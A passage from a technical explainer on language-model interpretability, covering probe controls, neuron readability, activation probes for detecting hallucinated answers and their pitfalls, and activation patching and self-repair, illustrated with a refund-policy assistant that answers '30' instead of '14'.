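A falling cosine also doesn't show that information about the token has been lost. If the embedding has length 1 and later layers add vectors at right angles to it with a combined length of 3, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 0.32, even though the sum still contains the whole embedding.

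Their other method, property inference, resembles the probing that can be used to detect errors. It trains a small model to predict a word's properties from its embedding, such as "has fur" for "dog". Researchers take a high score as evidence that the embedding contains this knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues used three published lists of properties. McRae (541 words) and Buchanan (4,436 words) record whether a word has each property, while Binder (535 words) gives numerical ratings. They repeated the test with shuffled properties and with random values. They also predicted each list from itself, which gives an upper limit on the score the method can reach.

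| List and measure | Real properties (ceiling) | Shuffled properties (ceiling) | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, F1 for the top ten properties | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.01 |
| Buchanan, same measure | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.01 |
| Binder, rank correlation | 0.74 (0.90) | 0.30 (0.59) | 0.01 |

An F1 of 0.25 is close to the ceiling of 0.27, the highest score the method can reach on that list. The shuffled scores show that a predictor can reach 0.10 on McRae without using what words mean, perhaps by naming common properties for every word.

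Shuffled properties scored well below real ones in Abdelhalim and colleagues' figures, although the paper says they scored nearly as well. The shuffled scores are 33–41% of the real ones. As a share of their own ceilings, shuffled scores reach 51–77% and real scores 82–93%. Real properties also do better on a measure of whether the predicted properties give a word the right ten neighbours: 0.37 against 0.19 for shuffled ones on McRae, 0.18 against 0.02 on Buchanan, and 0.56 against 0.19 on Binder. Some of each real score is an artefact, but most of it seems to depend on a real match between embeddings and properties.

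Two other controls are hard to interpret. Replacing each word's correct category with a random one, so that a dog might become a vehicle, lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23, but a large drop was unlikely because all the other properties stayed correct. The paper also reports high correlations after replacing Binder's ratings with differences in word length, which have nothing to do with meaning. But embeddings may well contain information about word length, since short words tend to be common, and in that case the method detected information that was really there.

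The study covers less than its title suggests. The only model it names is BERT, a 2018 design that reads text in both directions and doesn't write answers. The property tests used the embeddings from before the first layer, where a word has the same vector in every text, so the results don't apply to an activation at layer 18 that depends on two policy pages. The tests also didn't use a lens or a sparse autoencoder. However, shuffling labels is a check that applies to all of these methods. A developer who trains a classifier to detect "the model is using the outdated page" from activations should also train the same classifier on shuffled labels. An accuracy of 85% is weak evidence if the shuffled version reaches 80%.

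### Perhaps the neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they thought individual neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be interpreted. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this view was largely mistaken. He had helped to establish that view through work on an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

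In his account, a neuron's apparently unrelated responses mostly develop from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each neuron has two "poles", because its activation can be positive or negative. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions; 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

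Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be to be left out of the audit. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which some readers will count as one theme and others as three. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and advises against relying on any single score.

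*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Labels that fit only strong activations are therefore less of a concern, since the model predicts text almost as well with the strong activations alone. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and a wrong answer decided by a gap of 1.4 could depend on activations that hardly affect that average.

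Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 9 or 10 and wrongly flag about 500, so the neuron would fire in only about 2% of the flagged passages. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions are good, but they miss about a quarter of what matters even where neurons fire strongly, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several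 unrelated functions.

Replies to the essay were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata accepts that combinations of neurons may matter and that the question is open.

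*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the reply most relevant to debugging, measured how many neurons a model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger dense models (those that use all their neurons for every token) needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all of the largest model's needed neurons had perfect labels, reading them at one per second would take 79 hours for a single token. A developer would have to rank them by their contribution to the gap between "30" and "14" and read only the top few, which would miss any effect that thousands of small contributions produce together.

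inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% of neurons kept in Tigges and colleagues' test leaves out a block that runs for every token. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would bring this down to 12%, so the original claim is weaker than it looked but far from refuted.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to store extra features along nearly perpendicular directions (superposition), but expects the neurons in the feed-forward layers not to. The argument is that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, developers could read the feed-forward layers neuron by neuron but would still need a lens or a dictionary to read the stream, including everything that attention heads copy into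 it from the two policy pages.

It also matters which texts the neurons were tested on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for results on gibberish, on malicious prompts and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. If a neuron labelled "refund policies" fires in a chat about refunds, the label doesn't meet that standard. A neuron that responds to expiry dates, and fires in the chats that end in "14" but not in those that end in "30", would give the developer something to test.

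## Can internal signals warn that an answer is wrong?

An error detector needs only a reliable correlation with wrong answers, whereas an explanation has to identify something that changes the answer. For example, if a neuron fires in most chats that end in "14" and few that end in "30", a developer can treat its inactivity as a warning of a wrong answer before anyone knows how the neuron affects the answer.

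Most research on detectors concerns hallucinations. Some studies use the word for any fluent statement that is false, and others only for statements that the documents in the prompt don't support. In the refund case, "30" is a hallucination only in the first sense, because it is false but the outdated page supports it.

### How to train a probe

The simplest detector that uses activations is a linear probe. A developer might collect 5,000 of the assistant's answers, mark each one as right or wrong, and record one activation $h$ per answer. The probe converts the activation into a probability that the answer is wrong:

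$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a single number. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to reduce a loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a wrong answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a right one. An output of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the answer is wrong and 2.13 if it is right.

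The developer also has to choose which layer and tokens to use. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared these choices on answers based on retrieved documents, the kind the refund assistant writes. It reports AUC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In four models, averaging a middle layer's activations over the whole answer gave 0.73–0.80. Using the last layer instead lowered AUC by 0.05–0.08, and using only the second-to-last token of the answer gave 0.63–0.70.

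Other researchers have had good results with layers near the end of the model, so it is worth choosing the layer separately for each task. The usual method is cross-validation, which means training the probe on four-fifths of the training answers, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for testing. Using the test answers to choose the layer would make the probe look better than it is.

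A separate test set is essential because a probe can memorise its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their largest probe, which had 5,120 weights, on 15,090 answers. It reached an AUC of 0.9995 on those answers but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each activation to 512 numbers before training raised the test AUC to 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. The developer should also keep all answers about the same document in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe may just recognise the document.

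### Invented names in long answers

The strongest evidence for probes on long answers comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Their probes flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in the answers. They then applied the logistic formula to every token and gave each entity the highest score of any token in it, because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

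They compared the probes with measures that need no activations. Two of these use token probabilities. Perplexity, for a single token, is 1 divided by its probability, so "30" at 80% has a perplexity of 1.25. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the model gives "30" a probability of 80% and "14" a probability of 20%, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens split it evenly. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning, then applies the same formula to the groups. If eight of ten answers are "30 days" or "a month" and the other two are "14 days" or "two weeks", the semantic entropy is also 0.50.

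| Test and model | Perplexity or entropy, whichever was better | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| Long factual answers, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| Long medical answers, 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| Long medical answers, 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| Short trivia answers, 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
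| Short trivia answers, 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Mathematics, 70B | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

All figures are AUCs. The probes are clearly more accurate on long answers, including the medical ones, which come from a dataset they weren't trained on. On the smaller model, entropy beats the probe at trivia, and semantic entropy matches the probe at mathematics. There, the probe's main advantage over semantic entropy is that it needs less computation, because it reuses activations the model computes anyway. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Token entropy also adds almost no computation, so it is a good first method to try for short answers.

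The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers and the other measures used none. The labels also contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

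Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC on short ones, but probes trained on short answers fell about 0.10 AUC behind on long ones. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

A more powerful version also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters inside the model. It scored 0.905 on the 70-billion-parameter model's long factual answers, but adapters can change what the model writes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, this version caught 72% of the invented ones, compared with 65% for the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues don't consider that reliable enough for production.

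### A second model can do the reading

Obeso and colleagues also tested probes on models reading answers that other models had written. These probes usually scored within 0.02–0.04 AUC of probes on the models that wrote the answers. Much of the signal must therefore come from the text, or from information about the subject stored in the reading model, rather than from anything specific to generating the answer.

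Rathmayr and colleagues built their detector on this idea. A separate model, the observer, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses only the observer's activations. On 2,700 test answers from six models, observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large, a detector that only classifies text. Averaging the scores from LettuceDetect-large and the largest observer gave an AUC of 0.924, so the two methods complement each other.

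The same observers scored only 0.42–0.73 when asked directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported. But Rathmayr and colleagues tried a single untuned prompt, and these observers are small by current standards. A much stronger judge model might do far better, but it would need more compute than the observers, which took 0.06–0.2 seconds per answer.

This design suits application builders because it works even when the model that answers is available only through an API. However, detecting an error this way doesn't explain it. The observer contains none of the heads or neurons that produced "30", so its activations can't show which of them were responsible.

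### A detector built from attention sinks

Attention weights can also feed a detector, even though they explain little. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, presented SinkProbe at the machine-learning conference ICML. It measures how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens. With $T$ tokens numbered from 0, the sink score of token $i$ in one head is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens:

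$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1}A_{u,i}$$

$A_{u,i}$ is the attention weight from position $u$ to position $i$. Suppose the first token in a four-token text receives weights of 1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Its sink score is 3.1/4, or about 0.78. If the second token receives 0.3 from itself and 0.1 from each of the last two tokens, its score is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

SinkProbe sorts the scores in each attention head and keeps the largest few, without recording which tokens they belong to. For Llama-3.2-3B, ten scores from each of 672 heads give 6,720 numbers, which a logistic regression converts into a probability that the answer is wrong. When Binkowski and colleagues trained the regression to use as few of these numbers as possible, it needed only 1–4% of them.

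SinkProbe had the highest AUC in 23 of 28 combinations of four models, of up to 12 billion parameters, and seven datasets of questions and mathematics problems, with scores from 0.76 to 0.90. The margins were mostly around 1%, and the rivals were all attention-based too, so this is weak evidence that attention is the best signal. On TriviaQA, SinkProbe scored 0.835 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.878 with Mistral-Nemo, while plain entropy scored 0.938 in the test by Obeso and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B. The models and labels differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer should try entropy before recording any attention. SinkProbe also needs all the attention weights, which fast inference engines never store.

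Binkowski and colleagues suspect that hallucinations coincide with attention shifting from the input to sinks. They call the signal correlational and leave testing causation to future work. Many of the lower-ranked sinks were punctuation, spaces and answer-format markers in the answer itself. Perhaps difficult questions lead to both more errors and longer answers with more punctuation. Sink scores would then predict errors well, even though changing the attention would not fix any of them.

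### Do sparse autoencoder features beat plain probes?

A probe can also take the feature strengths of a sparse autoencoder as its input. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helps a probe on unfamiliar data. They expected it to, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The probe had to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including some disguised with tricks absent from the training data.

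A plain linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single sparse autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new tricks. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost 0.04–0.05 AUC on unfamiliar requests, so the reconstruction had dropped relevant information. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

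The task wasn't about wrong answers, and a baseline of 0.999 left almost no room for the features to improve on it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. For Llama-2 7B, features scored slightly higher than a plain probe on question answering (0.71 against 0.69), but slightly lower on turning data into text (0.64 against 0.66) and on summaries (0.62 against 0.64). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found no way of adding features to ordinary probes that consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods.

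Features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the flaw before training the final probes. They think simpler methods could have found it too.

### What a 2% error rate does to an alarm

A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are, which AUC doesn't take into account. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones.

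| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, or about 25%, are right. To make half of them right while still catching 160 errors, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, the original detector would raise 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 80% of its alarms would be right.

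If only a quarter of the answers a detector flags are wrong, blocking all of them would annoy customers. The detector could still save a developer a lot of reading, since flagged answers contain errors at 12 times the overall rate. But the 40 errors it misses may have different causes, so the developer should also read a random sample of unflagged answers.

Real detectors show the same effect. On Rathmayr and colleagues' full test set, where 35% of answers were faulty, the largest probe had an F1 of 0.76. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were faulty, the probe's F1 fell to 0.40, although its AUC was still above 0.8. A threshold that works on the training data can therefore work badly in use. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training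 data, and that one of them flagged far too much on datasets with few errors. The remedy is to set the threshold on a random sample of the assistant's own answers, large enough to contain a reasonable number of errors.

### Shortcuts

Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors can raise their scores on RAGTruth, a popular benchmark, by recognising the task. Llama-2 7B made errors in 86% of its answers when it turned structured data into text, but in only about half when it answered questions or summarised. The researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others, and it scored an AUC of 0.712. Three published detectors that read the model's internals scored 0.704, 0.714 and 0.746.

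The data-to-text prompts were in JSON, which is full of braces and quotation marks, and a linear probe could recognise them perfectly from the activations. A detector could therefore score well by detecting braces. The token-based version of ReDeEP, one of the published methods, had an AUC of 0.73 on all tasks together, but 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the three tasks separately. In the shop, a probe could learn that questions about refunds often get wrong answers and flag every refund question, which would score well on a test that also included questions about opening hours.

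Researchers can expose this by computing the AUC within each task or topic and by comparing the probe with a rule that uses only the topic. Rathmayr and colleagues ran the first check on the same benchmark. Their largest probe's AUC fell from 0.894 overall to an average of 0.859 within tasks, so most of its performance didn't depend on telling the tasks apart.

Answer length needs a similar check, because longer answers have more room for errors. In the same data, length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the probe's AUC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its success.

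Testing on a different dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, the detectors scored close to chance, with the plain probe at 0.51. They concluded that such detectors could not yet generalise, which now looks too pessimistic given the medical results of Obeso and colleagues. The observer probes scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering from a second benchmark but only 0.64–0.70 on its summaries, even though their training had included summaries, so developers can't assume that a probe trained on one kind of task will work on the same kind of task in another dataset.

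### After a model update

Fine-tuning can move the direction that a probe reads. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that small updates to Qwen2.5-3B lowered the AUC of existing probes by 0.08–0.10. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining probes on the new activations recovered most of such losses, so the information was usually still there.

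Retraining a probe requires labels, but it may be possible to repair one without retraining. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps of the model. Fitting a linear map between the old and new versions' activations on the same texts restored the probes in all nine cases, without any labels.

Probes don't always become less reliable when a model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts kept working on distilled successors, which are models trained to imitate another model's outputs, even though the activations had changed measurably. Much of this evidence concerns monitors for harmful requests or private data, so an error detector could lose more or less reliability than these monitors did.

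Smaller changes also affect probes. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran some at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUC fell by 0.02–0.16. Their observer stays the same when the answering model changes, which removes one source of drift. Leaving one answering model out of the training data lowered AUC by at most about 0.02, though all six answering models date from 2023.

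A developer can check for drift by keeping a few hundred labelled answers and rerunning the probe on them after every update. If the probe's AUC falls, training a new probe on the updated activations shows whether the information has moved or disappeared.

### Errors that look like knowledge

The most serious problem is that a wrong answer can look like a remembered fact inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training data, and the same association would produce a correct answer about where Obama studied.

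One test separates errors that rely on an association with the subject from blind guesses. It blocks attention from the subject's name and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the change is larger than the average for correct answers, the error counts as relying on an association. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this criterion. Among the most popular subjects, the share was about 29%.

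| Signal in Llama-3-8B | AUC, errors from associations | AUC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Activations detect errors that come from associations somewhat better than token probability does, but not reliably. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true.

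In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such errors. They trained models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted other facts, such as a birthplace, and varied the strength of that link. As the link grew stronger, probes, entropy, perplexity and an attention score all became worse at detecting false answers about unfamiliar people. They then tested existing models, including GPT-5, on real questions, asking each question ten times. A model's ten answers agreed more often when the subject and the model's answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. Agreement among repeated answers therefore does not rule out an error caused by a strong misleading association.

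If "30" comes from the shop terms in the training data, it is probably this kind of error. If it comes from the outdated page, a detector of unsupported statements would be right not to flag it, because the page does support the answer. A developer can test for both problems by collecting wrong answers that the model repeats in at least nine of ten attempts, including some that follow an outdated page, and mixing them with equally consistent right answers. If the detector's AUC on this set is close to 0.5, its failure to flag a confident answer is no evidence that the answer is correct.

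## How can a developer test whether an internal signal caused the error?

A probe that flags most of the wrong refund answers, or a head that attends to the outdated page in all of them, gives the developer only a correlation. To test for a cause, the developer has to change the signal while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. The two main ways to do this are ablation, which removes the output of one part of the model, and activation patching, which replaces that output with the one the same part produced in another run.

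### Removing a part

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero, a value that later layers may never receive in normal use. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts instead, which Kadem and Zheng describe as less likely to produce unusual activations. Resample ablation uses the head's output from an unrelated text.

All three ablations can remove more than the developer wants to test. A head that writes to the stream at "within" may carry the refund period, but it may also carry the information that the text is in English or that a number comes next. If the model writes "a" after the ablation, the developer learns only that the head affected the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations because it lets the developer choose what differs between the two runs.

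### Copying one activation across

For the refund case, the developer needs a good run that matches the failing one. One option is to replace the outdated page with neutral text of the same token length, perhaps about gift wrapping. Every later token then keeps its position, and both prompts end in "You can get a refund within".

Each run's score here is "14" minus "30", so higher is better. The failing run scores −1.4 and the good run +2.6. That difference shows, without any internal signal, that the page caused the error in this chat. Patching can help find the parts of the model that carried the page's influence.

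The developer saves the activations from the good run, then runs the failing prompt again and overwrites one head's output at "within" with the saved vector. All later layers compute as usual. Suppose the score is now +0.6. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{failing}}{\text{good}-\text{failing}}=\frac{0.6+1.4}{2.6+1.4}=0.5$$

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the good run's score. After the patch, "14" is the more probable answer, with odds of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8 to 1.

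This proves that, for this pair of prompts, changing one head's output was enough to reverse the model's preference. It doesn't prove that the head read the outdated page directly, since an earlier head may have copied "30" to a comma's position and the patched head may only have passed it on. It also doesn't prove that the head is the only cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a failed patch doesn't prove a part is irrelevant, because the value from the successful run may not fit the failing run, or several parts may do the same job.

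### From one patch to a search

*PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers normally test patches across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts instead of reporting a single patch. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and then smaller ones.

The developer can skip positions before the outdated page, because their activations are identical in both runs. Copying the stream at "within" after the last layer is also uninformative, since the logits depend only on that stream and the score must be +2.6. The useful results come from the positions and layers in between. Suppose that copying the stream at the page's "30" restores most of the score up to layer 14 and none of it after layer 20, while copying it at "within" restores none up to layer 14 and most after layer 20. The information probably moved in layers 15 to 20,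 so the developer can start with the 192 heads in those layers instead of all 1,024.

Path patching is a more precise method that changes only what one part of the model receives from another. It can show whether a second attention head passes on the first head's information or separately boosts or cancels the first head's effect.

The developer should then confirm the result on fresh prompts. Suppose the search finds five heads. The developer could patch all five at once in 50 new failing chats, each with its own matched good run, and do the same with five random heads from the same layers. If the chosen heads change the answer to "14" in 40 chats and the random ones in 3, the finding holds up. If the random heads change it in 35, almost any disturbance to those layers would have worked.

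### Restoring and breaking

The patch above restores the right answer in a failing run. The developer can also copy the failing run's activation into the good run to see whether it breaks the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that they test different things.

| Direction of the copy | What a large effect shows about "14" | What it shows about the error |
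|---|---|---|
| Good run into failing run | the good value is sufficient to restore it | the failing value was necessary for the error |
| Failing run into good run | the good value is necessary to keep it | the failing value is sufficient to cause the error |

Suppose two heads both carry "30" from the outdated page, and either one is enough to produce the error. Restoring one head in the failing run changes nothing, because the other still produces "30". A developer who ran only this test would wrongly rule out both heads. Breaking either head in the good run produces "30", so that test identifies both. If the error instead needs both heads together, restoring either one fixes the answer, but breaking only one does nothing. It is therefore worth running both tests before ruling out a head.

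### Why the shares need not add up

A head that recovers half the gap isn't necessarily responsible for half of it. If one head copies "30" to a comma and a second copies it from there to "within", patching either could recover the same half. Adding the two shares would count that half twice.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse such overlaps as interactions, meaning that one part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose that breaking the refund head in the good run lowers the score from +2.6 to +1.8. The effect is 0.8, or a fifth of the gap, although restoring the same head recovered 2.0. The interaction is the sum of the two unpatched scores minus the sum of the two patched ones:

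$$(2.6-1.4)-(0.6+1.8)=-1.2$$

This equals the difference between the two effects, 0.8 and 2.0. The negative sign means that the head matters less when the rest of the model is in its good state, perhaps because other heads also support "14".

Interactions between components can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task lowered it by more, about 4.7.

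They also ranked heads by restoring effect and by breaking effect. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to about 0.51 when all the names were different, and to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. This is a good reason to make the two prompts as similar as possible.

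Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally can't determine whether a head's measured effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Suppose the score is a cubic polynomial in the heads' outputs, and each output depends linearly on the earlier ones. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, but single-head patches determine only 7 combinations of them. With five heads, it has 56 coefficients, and single-head patches determine only 16 combinations.

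Kadu and colleagues propose testing directly whether two heads interact, by changing the earlier head and then measuring the later head's effect again. For one well-known pair in the GPT-2 small task, the later head's effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts found a similar change. The result covers only this pair, and they call it exploratory, but it shows that interactions are sometimes small enough to ignore. A developer who suspects two heads can run the same check.

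### Later layers make up for the loss

Removing an important part may have little effect because later parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they did this in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the top answer's logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. The team had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

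Suppose a head in the refund case directly contributes −2.0 to the score. Removing it should raise the score from −1.4 to +0.6. If later layers cancel 70% of that change, the score reaches only −0.8 and the assistant still outputs "30". The developer might wrongly conclude that the head hardly mattered. They can check for this by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it, since a large difference suggests that later layers compensated.

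*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. On average, later parts of the model made up for only some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly. For the same head, they made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

Perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head came from the rescaling before the unembedding. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda mostly measured the logit of the correct token, which this growth can change noticeably. A 2% increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but changes a logit difference of 1.4 by only 0.03. A developer who measures the logit of "14" minus the logit of "30" will therefore see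 less of this effect.

Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation is less of a problem for finding the important parts than for measuring them, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their effect. This is reassuring for a first search, but less so for a search on one kind of prompt, such as refund questions, because they accept that compensation could be complete there.

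Some of this counteraction happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was most common at numbers, dates and punctuation, which are the tokens that matter in the refund case. A layer may therefore push the output strongly towards "30" before the next layer partly undoes it. Patching measures the effect that remains after these corrections, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

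### The comparison prompt and the score

Patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the outdated page with text about gift wrapping removes the number, the refund wording and the conflict between the pages together. Changing only "30" to "14" on that page would find the parts that respond to the number. Adding a notice that the policy has expired would test how the model handles dates. These three tests could identify different sets of attention heads, and all three sets could be correct.

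*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* measured how much such choices matter. Earlier research had located factual recall in GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The paper compared this with swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". Noise produced a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak from swapping.

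Noise also seems to disrupt the model's normal workings. In the "John and Mary" task, the heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that guide them recovered the right name's logit after a swap but not after noise. The paper recommends swapping whenever a suitable replacement exists.

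The choice of score changed the results too. With swapped subjects, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when the paper measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when it measured the logit difference. Probability can also hide parts of the model that work against the right answer. If the right answer starts at 3%, such a part can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, however strong its effect.

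A developer who uses the logit difference should still check the two logits separately, because a patch that damages the model can also raise the score. If such a patch lowers both logits to 3.0, the score rises from −1.4 to 0. That counts as recovering 35% of the gap, even though "14" has become less likely relative to most other tokens.

### States that never occur naturally

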